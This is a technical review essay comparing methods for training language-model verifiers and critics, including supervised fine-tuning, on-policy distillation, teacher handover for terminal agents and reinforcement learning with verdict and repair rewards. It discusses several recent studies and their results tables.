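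Stronger agents were better at repair but not at detection. GPT-5.5 detected about 50% of its wrong solutions, while the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B detected 70%. But GPT-5.5 repaired 75% of the errors it detected, and Qwen3.5-9B repaired only 24%. As with self-correction, the errors that strong models still make may be the harder ones.

Luo and colleagues first have the student work on a task until it has a complete solution, right or wrong. The teacher, GLM-5.2, then takes over with the same history and machine state. They give it a temporary instruction to check the solution, repair any fault and check again. If the final result passes the grader, they remove the instruction and use the run as a training example. The student's work, including its mistakes, stays in the context, but the SFT loss covers only what the teacher did after taking over. Wu and Raghunathan's unsuccessful verifier used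 the same combination of student errors and teacher text.

For comparison, Luo and colleagues also trained each student on runs in which the teacher did the whole task. They used only tasks on which both methods produced a successful run, which left about 7,500 examples per student. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on the first attempt, averaged over three test runs. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, tests how well the training carries over to a different kind of task.

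| Student and test | Untrained | Full teacher runs | Handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion, Terminal-Bench | 26.59 | 27.72 | 36.33 |
| 27 billion, Terminal-Bench | 46.44 | 55.06 | 63.30 |
| 35 billion, Terminal-Bench | 38.20 | 45.32 | 49.81 |
| 9 billion, SWE-bench | 62.00 | 36.13 | 59.80 |
| 27 billion, SWE-bench | 70.53 | 64.13 | 72.73 |
| 35 billion, SWE-bench | 65.73 | 53.47 | 70.00 |

On Terminal-Bench, each student's worst test run after handover training was better than its best run after training on full teacher runs. So SFT on a teacher's words can produce large gains when the errors are the student's own. But unlike Wu and Raghunathan's verifier, these students could run their solutions and see the results.

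The two methods differ in more than whose errors the student sees. With full teacher runs, the student also has to imitate how the teacher solves the task from the start, which may be why the smallest student lost 26 points on SWE-bench. The handover method also adds the instruction to check and repair.

Better checking explains less than half of the handover's advantage. Averaged over the three students, the handover led by 7.12 points on Terminal-Bench. The handover students gained 26.97 points of accuracy between the first complete solution and the end of the run, while the others gained 23.97. This difference accounts for 3 of the 7 points. The other 4 came from better first solutions, although the handover loss does not cover that part of the task. Luo and colleagues suggest that learning to check and repair may also influence earlier decisions.

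In a further experiment, Luo and colleagues varied the source of the errors. They trained the 9-billion-parameter student on four sets of runs that covered the same tasks but differed in which model had written the first solution. In every set, GLM-5.2 did the checking and repair, and the loss covered only that part.

| Source of the first solution | Tasks solved (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
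| The student itself, 9 billion | 33.33 | 1.40 |
| Sibling, 27 billion | 31.46 | 4.21 |
| Sibling, 35 billion | 31.83 | 5.05 |
| The teacher, GLM-5.2 | 29.21 | 2.42 |

The student did best with its own solutions, but their lead over its two siblings' solutions is well within the spread of the test runs. Their lead over the teacher's solutions is 4.12 points, or fewer than four of the 89 tasks. The spread comes from repeated tests, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary if Luo and colleagues trained the models again. Taken at face value, the source of the errors accounts for about half of the 8.61 points by which the handover beat full teacher runs for this student. A sibling's errors may work nearly as well as the student's own, in which case a developer could reuse one set of flawed solutions for a whole family of models.

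### More errors, or the right ones?

A student's solutions might make better training material simply because more of them are wrong. On Terminal-Bench, 45% of GLM-5.2's first complete solutions were right, compared with 12% of Qwen3.5-9B's, so a teacher that takes over from the student has more to fix.

In *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy*, Gao, Zou and Marttinen (2026) counted the errors in both kinds of material. They trained three student models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, as agents for tasks such as online shopping and office work. The teacher was a frozen copy of the student whose prompt included advice about general strategies and common failures. At each step, an agent reads the history of the task so far and writes its next action. Either model can produce the history, and either can write the action. In all four combinations, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities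 for each token of that action.

Between 82.7% and 85.0% of the student's histories contained an uncorrected error, compared with 14.0% to 19.1% of the teacher's. The teacher noticed about 80% of these errors in the student's histories and about 90% in its own. In both cases, it took a suitable step to correct more than four in five of the errors it noticed. For the 8-billion-parameter student, these rates imply that 54% of examples with student histories show a correction, compared with 14% of those with teacher histories.

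This nearly fourfold difference had a modest effect. When the teacher wrote the actions, using the student's histories instead of the teacher's changed the success rate by between −0.6 and +3.9 points across the three students and four sets of tasks, and raised it in 10 of the 12 cases. The effect is about as large as the 4.12 points that Luo and colleagues found, and the greater number of errors could explain both. Neither experiment kept the number of errors equal, so neither shows that the student's particular kinds of error matter.

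Training on student histories may matter more once the student has made an error. Gao and colleagues had the trained versions of one student continue from 100 faulty histories on each of three sets of tasks. The version trained on student histories with teacher actions corrected the most errors and completed the most tasks. The faulty histories came from the untrained student, so the test doesn't measure how well each version handles the new mistakes it makes after training.

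When the student also wrote the actions, using its own histories instead of the teacher's lowered the success rate by 2.3 to 10.2 points. This combination was the worst of the four in every case, even though it is the most on-policy. One reason seems to be that the teacher can do little to help after a poor start. Gao and colleagues had the teacher write the next action in student histories with uncorrected errors, either from scratch or after a beginning written by the student. Language models judged whether each continuation was appropriate.

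| What the teacher continues from | 8 billion (% appropriate) | 14 billion (% appropriate) |
|---|---|---|
| History only | 80.2 | 83.8 |
| History and student's reasoning | 70.7 | 76.0 |
| History, reasoning and half of the student's command | 56.2 | 60.2 |

Examples with student-written histories and actions were still useful as part of a mixture. For one student, an equal mixture of all four combinations of student or teacher histories and actions scored 0.5 to 3.3 points higher than student histories with teacher actions alone. Replacing the fully student-written examples with fully teacher-written ones made the mixture worse. Moving most of the fully student-written examples to the second half of training raised final success by 2.0 to 2.9 points, perhaps because by then the student was writing histories that the teacher could usefully continue.

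## Must the critique be in the student's own words?

Luo and colleagues' terminal agents improved greatly after SFT on text in which a teacher continued from the student's own mistakes. But Wu and Raghunathan saw no gain when they fine-tuned their verifier on a teacher's critiques of the student's own mistakes. Their self-trained verification method, which did work, kept the same teacher and the same mistakes but had the student write the critiques.

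### One teacher, two ways to learn from it

Qwen3-8B repeatedly revises its solution using feedback from a verifier built from the same model, until the verifier accepts the solution or 20 rounds have passed. The teacher is also Qwen3-8B, but with the reference solution in its prompt.

The SFT verifier copies verdicts and feedback that this teacher has written. In self-trained verification, the student reads a problem $x$ and an attempt $y$, writes its own critique, and learns by minimising

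$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[D\big(V_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y)\,\big\|\,V^\star(\cdot\mid x,y,y^\star)\big)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta).$$

Here $V_\theta$ is the student, $V^\star$ is the teacher and $y^\star$ is the reference solution. The last term, weighted by $\lambda$, is RL with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict. $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint. In the earlier example, where the student gives "correct" a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.01, $D$ is 0.25, well below the forward and reverse KL. $D$ cannot exceed $\log 2$, about 0.69, so a few extreme disagreements cannot dominate the training.

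Wu and Raghunathan took difficult problems from DAPO, a collection of competition mathematics, and sorted them by how often Qwen3-8B solved them in 32 tries. The Hard set contains problems it solved at least once but less than 20% of the time, and the Hardest set contains problems it never solved. Each set has about 150 test problems, and they ran the loop 32 times on every problem.

The SFT verifier did no better than an untrained one. RL on the verdict alone helped only marginally. Adding a reward for feedback quality, graded by GPT-5.2 instead of the grader Shao and colleagues trained, had little effect. With self-trained verification, the generator finished at 27.4% on Hard and 5.5% on Hardest. With the untrained 8B verifier, it reached 20.6% on Hard, so the relative improvement there was about a third. The doubling that Wu and Raghunathan report must therefore come from Hardest, where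 it means solving about eight problems per pass through the set instead of four.

They also note that the trained loop beat Qwen3-32B, a generator four times larger, which scored 17.8% and 2.7% without a verifier. The untrained loop had already beaten Qwen3-32B on Hard.

The gains were larger on SciKnowEval, a set of science questions sorted in the same way. Training the verifier raised the score from 2.1% to 21.0% on the hardest questions and from 11.4% to 42.4% on the hard ones. Qwen3-235B-A22B, a model about 30 times larger, scored 8.0% and 23.6% without a verifier. But when a question has only a few possible answers, a generator can find the right one by elimination from correct rejections alone, so the science results don't separate the value of the verdicts from that of the feedback.

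A further test in mathematics separates the effect of feedback from that of verdicts. Wu and Raghunathan replaced every verdict with the true one and changed only the feedback. In the baseline, the generator was told only that its solution appeared to be wrong. Feedback from the untrained verifier added 5.2 points on Hard by the last round, and feedback from the trained verifier added another 3.2. In the ordinary loop, the trained verifier led the untrained one by 6.8 points. If the contributions are additive, better feedback accounts for a little under half of that lead and better verdicts for the rest.

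Practice on its own text made the verifier more useful, but its feedback was still incoherent. On the counting problem, it rejected the answer 54 and no longer ended by endorsing it. It still claimed that the student had considered only three odd sums, and it added a case with two even sums, though neither case can occur. But it also mentioned sums divisible by 4, the source of the 24 wrongly counted triples. On another problem, about a slow watch, it called an elapsed time of 140 hours incorrect, recalculated it and got 140 hours again. It then moved on to how much time the watch had lost, where the student had gone wrong.

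### What else changed besides the words

Wu and Raghunathan attribute the failure of SFT to the verifier's drift away from the teacher's text, but they did not measure this drift. The fine-tuned verifier's exposure bias, defined earlier, would measure it directly. They also say they make no general claim about whether on-policy training is better than SFT.

Their comparison of the SFT and distilled verifiers changes several things at once. The SFT verifier is trained on one sampled token at each position, while the distilled verifier is trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible token. Wang, Kacuila and colleagues found that training on the full probabilities can reduce exposure bias even when the teacher writes all the text. SFT also amounts to minimizing the forward KL divergence, while the distillation method uses a different divergence.

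The verdict reward is another difference. Wu and Raghunathan describe it as part of self-trained verification, but describe the SFT verifier only as trained on the teacher's traces. They don't report results for SFT with the reward or for distillation without it. The weak result for RL on verdicts alone suggests that the reward doesn't explain the whole gain, but adding the reward could still have made the SFT verifier work. Ma and colleagues' larger gains in self-correction came only when they added RL after SFT.

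Wu and Raghunathan ran the true-verdict test only on the untrained and self-trained verifiers. Running it on the SFT verifier could have helped show whether the student's drift from the teacher's text is the problem. If it is, the theory predicts more damage to a critic's feedback than to its verdicts, so the SFT verifier's feedback should be poor even when the verdicts are true. Without that test, their results are good evidence that the whole method works on these problems, but much weaker evidence that it works because of who wrote the critique.

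Some of the benefit doesn't depend on the verifier judging its own model's errors either. When smaller verifiers were trained to judge the 8-billion-parameter generator, the generator scored 26.4% on Hard with a 4-billion-parameter verifier and 21.7% with a 1.7-billion-parameter one, compared with 27.4% with the trained 8-billion-parameter verifier. Before training, neither smaller verifier did better than the untrained 8-billion-parameter one.

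### Training the generator inside the loop

The generator can also learn from the loop. In verifier-in-the-loop training, Wu and Raghunathan freeze the trained verifier and train the generator with RL on whole sequences of attempt, feedback and revision, rewarding it when the last solution is right. They started from a generator that ordinary RL had stopped improving. The table shows the generator's average scores on Hard and Hardest.

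| Generator's training | First attempt (%) | After 20 rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL until it stopped improving | 23.7 | 30.4 |
| In the loop, with its own untrained feedback | 29.8 | 39.4 |
| Continuing from the first half of the reference solution | 29.1 | 38.5 |
| In the loop, with the self-trained verifier | 31.2 | 43.3 |

Spending the same compute on additional ordinary RL brought no gain. The first attempts improved even though the reward came only at the end of the loop. Most of that improvement did not need a trained verifier, since feedback from the generator itself, which never saw a reference solution, supplied 6.1 of the 7.5 points. The trained verifier made more difference after 20 rounds, when it led by about 4 points.

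Generators also differ in how well they use feedback. With the same amount of computation, the original Qwen3-8B did better by revising than by sampling fresh solutions for the verifier to choose from. The generator trained only by ordinary RL did better with fresh solutions, and Wu and Raghunathan suggest that it had never learned to use feedback. Good feedback can therefore produce no gain in a revision loop if the generator can't use it. This probably doesn't explain the SFT verifier's failure, because the original Qwen3-8B did respond to better feedback.

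### Removing one ingredient at a time

*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) varies the training method in a more controlled way. Its verifier reads a programming problem and two to five candidate programs, exactly one of which passes every test. It reasons about the programs without running them and picks the one it judges correct. Other models wrote the candidates, so the student never judges its own programs, and the candidates stay the same across training methods.

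The full method uses RL to train the student on long reasoning traces sampled from its current version (on-policy sampling), including traces that chose the wrong program. Venkatkrishna and colleagues removed one of these features at a time and gave every version the same number of updates. They removed on-policy sampling by using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on a fixed set of paired outputs and makes the better one in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. They removed wrong samples by using next-token prediction to train the student only on those of its own traces that named the right program. They removed long reasoning by starting from an ordinary chat model that wrote shorter explanations.

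The table gives the average percentage of correct choices over four test sets, with the cost of one training step. Guessing would score 32.1%. The DPO costs include making the paired data.

| Training | 1.5 billion | Cost | 14 billion | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 44.4 | $7.81 | 80.5 | $36.99 |
| No on-policy sampling | 21.1 | $5.95 | 73.9 | $7.09 |
| No wrong samples | 32.3 | $4.17 | about 68 | $12.91 |
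| No long reasoning | 35.4 | $0.59 | 54.3 | $9.46 |

On-policy sampling mattered most for the smallest verifier, whose score fell 23 points without it. The largest verifier's score fell by less than 7 points, a smaller drop than from removing either of the other ingredients, and the offline version used about a fifth of the compute. The 7-billion-parameter verifier fell in between, scoring 65.1% with the full method and 55.5% in a version that reused each batch of samples for several updates. Its offline version scored close to 55.5%.

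On-policy sampling made little difference for the two larger verifiers on the test set where the wrong programs still passed 70% to 90% of the tests. The offline verifier scored 51.2% at 7 billion parameters and 67.6% at 14 billion, while the full method scored 53.1% and 66.8%. At 1.5 billion the gap was wide, with 23.4% for the offline verifier and 40.7% for the full method.

Much of the gap at 1.5 billion parameters comes from unreadable answers, which count as wrong. The offline verifier gave a readable answer only 43% of the time. Since it was correct on 21.1% of all problems, about half of its readable answers must have been right, which is better than the full method's 44.4%. The readable answers may have been on easier problems, but the figures suggest that on-policy training taught the smallest student to finish its reasoning and state a choice more than it improved its judgement.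 Drift could cause this failure, since a small model that strays from its training text may never reach a verdict.

Training without wrong samples is SFT on the student's own words. It left the smallest student no better than guessing and the largest one below the offline version. If who wrote the text mattered most, this version should have done well. The student apparently also needs to learn which of its own critiques to stop writing, which neither this method nor ordinary SFT on a teacher's critiques can teach.

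Venkatkrishna and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the training runs, but the pattern for on-policy sampling held when the verifiers chose among 16 programs for each of 1,055 new problems. However, none of their versions uses SFT on a teacher's critiques, and a verifier that only has to name a program can pick the right one through faulty reasoning.

### Predicting a correction without making one

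*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, by Qiu and Agarwal (2026), includes a small pilot in which a teacher corrects the student's own errors. The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. A stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, marked an error in each of the student's wrong solutions and wrote an instruction for fixing it. The teacher was a copy of the student with the correct solution and this instruction in its prompt, and it continued the solution from the error. Qiu and Agarwal kept the continuations that reached the right answer and made sense without the hidden solution.

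Their baseline was on-policy distillation, in which the student solved problems and a copy of it that could see the solution supplied the target probabilities. They replaced 25%, 50% or 100% of these updates with SFT on the corrections. The more corrections the student trained on, the better it predicted corrections for new questions. But after 48 updates, all three versions recovered from errors less often than the baseline. The version trained only on corrections also scored below the untrained model on five sets of competition problems, by 7.25 points at 4 billion parameters and 2.42 points at 8 billion.

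This is what drift would look like, because the student gets better at predicting the teacher's text while its own text gets no better. But the test used only 25 questions for the smaller student and 20 for the larger, so one question is worth 4 or 5 percentage points, and the untrained models already solved 86% to 92% of them. The pilot also measured repair without asking the student for a verdict, and a student can repair a solution by starting again without noticing what was wrong.

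### Where a teacher's guidance runs out

If the student writes the text, the teacher has to give useful guidance on text it would not have written. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest that the teacher may continue the student's mistake. They selected problems that a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student solved at most 75% of the time, and trained the student on them by on-policy distillation from a 4-billion-parameter teacher that had no reference solution. In this and related set-ups, all eight configurations did worse than the untrained student. The student's predictions kept moving closer to the teacher's while its accuracy fell.

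The same procedure raised a weaker student's score on easier school problems from 43.6% to 48.2%, so the code was not at fault. Yang and colleagues conclude that distillation works when most of the student's text is right but can reinforce errors when most of it is wrong.

The evidence is thin. The main test has 30 problems, and the untrained student scored 46.7% in one run and 40.0% in two others. Three training runs of one configuration changed the score by −6.7, −20 and 0 points. On a different set of 30 problems, two of the trained models scored slightly higher than the untrained one. All eight configurations use the same student model, and most were tested on the same problems, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eight independent failures would be.

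Wu and Raghunathan trained on much harder problems and still saw gains. Their teacher had the reference solution, which may have stopped it from repeating the student's error. A teacher without that solution will probably continue "the correct count should be 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 =" with 54.

A teacher that has the solution can still miss the student's error. Qiu and Agarwal tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters as teachers. With the solution in the prompt, the teachers recovered from a student's error 74.5% to 88.5% of the time, at least 22 percentage points more than without it. They then judged two openings of the same student solution, one that stopped before the first error and one that included it. Even with the solution, they flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of the openings that contained an error. They judged both openings correctly in 6.5% to 13.0% of pairs, compared with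 the 25% expected from random guessing. Some of these failures were unreadable answers, but a teacher can evidently use a solution to recover from an error without detecting it.

This bears on the premise of self-trained verification, that a reference makes a flaw easy to find. Wu and Raghunathan's teacher has an easier task in one respect, because it reads a finished attempt and can compare the final answers, which is enough to reach a verdict. Finding the faulty step is closer to what Qiu and Agarwal tested. A teacher that only compares answers will give the student a sound verdict but only a guess at the reason for it.

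The teacher's guidance also weakens as the student's text gets longer. In *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026) had a 1.5-billion-parameter student begin solutions to competition problems and a 32-billion-parameter teacher finish them. The longer the student's part, the less often the teacher reached the right answer and the less confident it was about the next token. The teacher stayed much more confident when continuing its own text. In training, raising the student's token limit helped between 3,000 and 9,000 tokens, made little difference at about 16,000 and hurt at 39,000.

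On-policy distillation gives each token a reward of $\log q - \log p_\theta$, so an unsure teacher is little use. If the teacher gives "correct" and "wrong" a probability of 0.5 each, $\log q$ is the same for both, and any difference in reward comes from the student's probabilities. Liu and colleagues argue that training then reinforces whatever the student already prefers. The formula implies the opposite, since the expected reward is highest when the student also gives each word a probability of 0.5. Either way, the student doesn't learn which word is right.

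One remedy adds a reward for tokens that make the teacher more confident about the next token. It raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter student by 2.57 points across six mathematics and programming benchmarks. Critics may need this reward less than solvers do, perhaps because they write less. In the examples that Wu and Raghunathan print, each piece of feedback from the trained verifier is under 100 words, though any reasoning before the feedback would add to the length.

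A reference-conditioned teacher's advice can also depend on a solution that the student will never see. The teacher would then give different advice on the same prompt depending on what the solution contained, and the student can only learn some blend of it. The self-trained verifier's printed feedback often ends in general advice, such as to consider parity more carefully or to use coordinate geometry. A student would write this way if it had learned only the part of the teacher's advice that it could predict without the solution.

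Qiu and Agarwal found that guidance from a teacher that has the solution can do harm. When the student and teacher both wrote long reasoning, 100 updates of on-policy distillation from such a teacher lowered the students' scores on competition problems by 1.9 to 3.6 points. A modified version, which discounts guidance that comes only from the solution and keeps the student closer to its original behaviour, left students 0.7 to 1.9 points above their starting scores.

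They also found that a gain from such a teacher need not come from the solution. In their most successful runs, the teacher used Qwen3's long reasoning mode and the student did not. After 100 updates, students whose teachers saw only the problem outscored those whose teachers saw the solution, by 15.2 points at 4 billion parameters and 8.6 at 8 billion. Wu and Raghunathan describe a teacher and student that differ only in their prompts. If both used the same reasoning mode, the student would have had almost nothing to learn from the teacher without the reference, so the gains from distillation must come from the reference.

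### Why SFT worked for terminal agents and failed here

Three experiments used SFT on a teacher's text about the student's own errors, with conflicting results.

| | Terminal agents | Fine-tuned verifier | Correction pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Luo and colleagues | Wu and Raghunathan | Qiu and Agarwal |
| Teacher | Stronger model | Same model | Same model |
| Teacher sees the solution | No | Yes | Yes |
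| Student can test its work | Yes | No | No |
| Examples kept | Those that passed the grader | No filter described | Those with a right answer |
| Student size (billions) | 9, 27, 35 | 8 | 4, 8 |
| Result of SFT | Large gains | No gain | No better recovery |

Size is the easiest explanation to set aside. Luo and colleagues' smallest student, with 9 billion parameters, improved a lot on Terminal-Bench, while Wu and Raghunathan's 8-billion-parameter verifier did not improve. *Aletheia* suggests that larger students depend less on their own text, but the difference between 8 and 9 billion parameters is too small for that to matter. The 9-billion-parameter model is from a newer generation, which could matter more.

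Filtering is a more plausible explanation. Luo and colleagues kept only runs that passed the grader, so every example showed a check that led to a working solution. A critique that a teacher writes after comparing two answers has no comparable evidence that it works. Such evidence can matter a lot. Khalifa and colleagues' verifier did better with half as much data once they had matched every step to human labels. The correction pilot is evidence against filtering as the full explanation, because its examples also passed a filter, but it had only about 100 training questions for one student and 82 for the other. A developer could filter critiques by whether the generator's next attempt succeeds, but none of these three studies tried it.

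The terminal agents also got feedback from their environment, which the verifiers lacked. When an agent wrongly believes that its proof is sound, the compiler prints an error message, and the agent's next words depend on that message as well as on the mistaken belief. In the imitation-learning argument's terms, this feedback reduces $u$, the loss that follows from a wrong step. A verifier that begins with an impossible case has only its own sentence to continue from. Kang and colleagues' verifier, which judged terminal commands before they ran, is an intermediate case. SFT helped it only a little, and most of the clear mistakes that remained were about the effects of commands, which an agent discovers by running them.

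This can explain why SFT worked at all for the terminal agents, but not why they learned more from their own errors than from full teacher runs, because both groups had the same environment.

The teachers also differed in what they knew. Luo and colleagues' teacher had no information about the task that the student lacked, whereas Wu and Raghunathan's teacher could write sentences that the student could not derive from its prompt. Yet Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues also used SFT on critiques from a teacher with a reference solution, and it worked well. Their problems were school mathematics, where a student can often work out for itself what the reference solution contains. Qwen3-8B usually cannot do this on problems that it solves less than a fifth of the time.

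Hidden information cannot fully explain the failure, because self-trained verification used the same teacher and succeeded. But it could start the drift. After SFT, a verifier may open with a confident claim like its teacher's, such as a count of the triples, and get the number wrong. Its training text never continued from a wrong number, since the teacher always had the right one. In distillation, the student makes up numbers during training, and the teacher's probabilities train it to continue from them. If this is right, SFT on a teacher's critiques fails when the teacher has information the student lacks and nothing outside the critique can correct the student. Both conditions held for the fine-tuned verifier and the correction pilot, and neither held for the terminal agents, so these experiments cannot show which condition causes the failure.

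## What counts as having learned to judge?

Wu and Raghunathan measured how many problems the generator solved with help from their fine-tuned verifier, and found no gain. Khalifa and colleagues mainly measured whether their verifier's verdicts were correct, and found a large gain. A verifier could do well on one measure and poorly on the other, so some of the disagreement over SFT may come from the choice of measure.

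### Five measures

Take a pool of solutions of which a share $b$ is right. The error detection rate $d$ is the share of wrong solutions that the verifier rejects, and the false alarm rate $f$ is the share of right solutions that it rejects:

$$d = \frac{\text{wrong solutions rejected}}{\text{all wrong solutions}}, \qquad f = \frac{\text{right solutions rejected}}{\text{all right solutions}}.$$

Verdict accuracy $A$ is the share of all verdicts that are correct. The reliability of an acceptance, $P$, is the share of accepted solutions that are right:

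$$A = b(1-f) + (1-b)\,d, \qquad P = \frac{b(1-f)}{b(1-f) + (1-b)(1-d)}.$$

The gain that Lu and colleagues calculated for sampling until the verifier accepts is $P - b$.

The gain after refinement, $G$, is the share of solutions that are right after revision minus the share that were right before. Suppose the generator revises only rejected solutions, repairs a share $g$ of the wrong ones and spoils a share $h$ of the right ones. Then

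$$G = (1-b)\,d\,g - b\,f\,h.$$

If the generator repairs only one in ten of the wrong solutions the verifier rejects, catching more errors can raise verdict accuracy by 10 points while improving refinement by only 1 point.

A verifier's reliability matters most in a loop that ends at the first acceptance, as Wu and Raghunathan's does. Suppose a solution stays wrong and the verifier has an independent 80% chance of detecting the error in each round. The chance that the verifier accepts it within 20 rounds is $1-0.8^{20}$, or 99%. Wu and Raghunathan compared verifiers at points where the verifiers had accepted the same share of solutions, and found that the self-trained verifier's acceptances were three to five times as likely to be right as the untrained one's.

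### Better verdicts, few repairs

Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, measured both verdicts and repairs. Their students were Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1. A 32-billion-parameter model, also distilled from R1, wrote critiques of the students' own solutions. Tang and colleagues kept about 10,000 with the right verdict and fine-tuned the students on them. They tested the fine-tuned critics on AIME25, a 2025 competition for American school students, and let the generator revise each rejected solution once.

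| Student | Right at first (%) | Critic | Verdict accuracy (%) | Right after refinement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.4 | Untrained | 51.8 | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.4 | Fine-tuned | 80.6 | 15.0 |
| R1-distilled | 49.2 | Untrained | 71.5 | 52.1 |
| R1-distilled | 49.2 | Fine-tuned | 78.9 | 51.4 |

Qwen's verdict accuracy rose by almost 29 points, but its refinement score rose by only half a point. Tang and colleagues conclude that SFT produces superficial critics. In the critiques they examined, the critic often reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning, and its feedback was vague or just restated the problem.

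Verdict accuracy is a poor measure of judgment here because so few of Qwen's solutions were right. A critic that rejected every solution would score 85.6%, more than the fine-tuned critic did.

This calculation assumes that the verdict test had the same mix of right and wrong solutions as the generator's output. That is probably correct, because Tang and colleagues drew the test solutions at random from 128 samples for each AIME25 problem. They balanced their training data by keeping at most one right and one wrong solution per problem, but they describe no such step for the test.

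Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend a measure that does not depend on the mix. It is the average of the verifier's accuracy on right solutions and its accuracy on wrong ones:

$$B = \frac{(1-f) + d}{2}.$$

Any critic that ignores the solution scores 50%, no matter how often it rejects. The table compares three hypothetical critics on a pool in which 14.4% of solutions are correct.

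| Imaginary critic | $d$ (%) | $f$ (%) | Verdict accuracy (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) | Acceptances that are right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning | 79 | 10 | 80.6 | 84.5 | 42 |
| Rejects 93% at random | 93 | 93 | 80.6 | 50.0 | 14 |
| Rejects everything | 100 | 100 | 85.6 | 50.0 | None accepted |

The first two have the same verdict accuracy, 80.6%, as Tang and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen critic, whose balanced accuracy could be anywhere from 47% to 89%. The untrained critic's balanced accuracy could be anywhere from 30% to 72%. A critic that can't tell right from wrong could raise its verdict accuracy from 51.8% to 80.6% just by rejecting 93% of solutions instead of 53%. But if the test pool had equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, 80.6% is the balanced accuracy and the improvement is real.

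Another test suggests that the Qwen critic did learn a little. Tang and colleagues removed the solutions the critic rejected from a set of 64, then took a majority vote over the rest. The fine-tuned critic raised the score from 16.6% to 23.9% on AIME24, but only from 23.3% to 23.4% on AIME25. With the untrained critic, the scores were 21.2% on AIME24 and 22.7% on AIME25.

The distilled student gives firmer evidence that verdicts can improve without a matching improvement in repairs. About half of its solutions were right, so the mix of right and wrong solutions hardly affects the comparison. Its balanced accuracy must have risen from about 71% or 72% to about 79%. Refinement did not clearly improve. It fell from 52.1% to 51.4% in this experiment, but Tang and colleagues' main results give 50.0% and 51.3% for the same two critics, so the difference is too small to show whether refinement got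 better or worse. This does not prove that the feedback was bad. If the generator repaired one in ten of the errors that the critic rejected, 7.4 points of extra verdict accuracy would have added at most 0.7 points after refinement.

### Rewarding the repair

Tang and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned critics by RL with two rewards. Let $c$ be 1 if the solution is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\hat c$ be the critic's verdict. The generator writes $m$ revisions $y_1,\dots,y_m$ using the feedback, and $a$ is the correct answer. The critic earns $R_j + \lambda R_r$, where

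$$R_j = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \hat c = c\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad R_r = \begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{m}\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}[y_i = a] & \text{if } c = \hat c = 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The critic's first reward is for its verdict. The second is the share of revisions that are correct, and the critic can receive it only by rejecting a wrong solution. A critic that rejects the answer 54 and then calculates 54 again in its feedback would probably receive little of the second reward.

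Sampling eight revisions for every critique takes a lot of compute, so Tang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0 for the first 600 steps and to 1 for the next 300. The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-14B got right after one refinement. OlympiadBench is a larger set of olympiad problems.

| Critic's training | AIME25 | AIME24 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 14.4 | 13.7 | 45.8 |
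| Untrained | 14.5 | 13.7 | 45.8 |
| SFT | 15.0 | 15.2 | 46.6 |
| SFT, then RL on verdicts | 18.5 | 19.1 | 51.4 |
| The same, with more RL on verdicts | 19.6 | 21.7 | 53.6 |
| The same, with both rewards in the last stage | 21.2 | 23.0 | 55.7 |

The generator could evidently use better feedback than the critic had learned to write from SFT. But most of the improvement over SFT came from RL on verdicts alone, including 4.6 of the 6.2 points on AIME25. Rewarding repairs added 1.3 to 2.1 points across the three sets. For the distilled student, it added 1.2 points on AIME25 and nothing on the other two.

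Wu and Raghunathan found that RL on verdicts helped only marginally. One possible reason for the difference is output length. The Qwen critic's average output grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500 during RL, so RL may have helped by teaching it to think for longer. The distilled critic already wrote about 3,000 tokens before RL, and it gained less. Tang and colleagues had also removed the teacher's long reasoning from the Qwen critic's SFT data and kept only the final critiques, so the Qwen result does not test SFT on full reasoning traces.

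### Verdicts first, feedback second

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained the two skills in separate stages after finding that rewarding only the generator's revisions improves one kind of verdict at the expense of the other. When they rewarded a right final answer, the critic became too reluctant to ask for changes, like the models in Kumar and colleagues' experiments that learned to keep their first answers. The critic found fault too readily when the reward was 1 for correcting a wrong answer and only 0.2 for keeping a right one.

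Their first stage therefore rewards the critic only for correct verdicts. The second rewards it when the generator's revision is correct, keeps a smaller reward for correct verdicts, and penalises the critic for moving away from its first-stage behaviour. The generator is a separate copy of the same base model, already trained to revise its solutions in response to feedback.

Before RL, Xi and colleagues fine-tuned the critic on 6,000 critiques by Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, filtered by whether the generator's revision was right. This tests the filter missing from the three SFT experiments compared earlier. The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter student. "Refined" is the percentage of problems it got right after refinement, and "verdict" is the percentage of verdicts that were correct. AQuA is a set of multiple-choice algebra problems.

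| Critic's training | MATH refined | MATH verdict | GSM8K refined | GSM8K verdict | AQuA refined | AQuA verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 36.9 | – | 66.0 | – | 50.0 | – |
| SFT | 44.2 | 66.5 | 69.1 | 76.3 | 46.5 | 62.0 |
| SFT on its own critiques | 44.4 | 67.0 | 72.0 | 74.8 | 50.4 | 66.1 |
| RL on revisions only | 46.1 | 69.3 | 70.6 | 76.7 | 53.5 | 62.2 |
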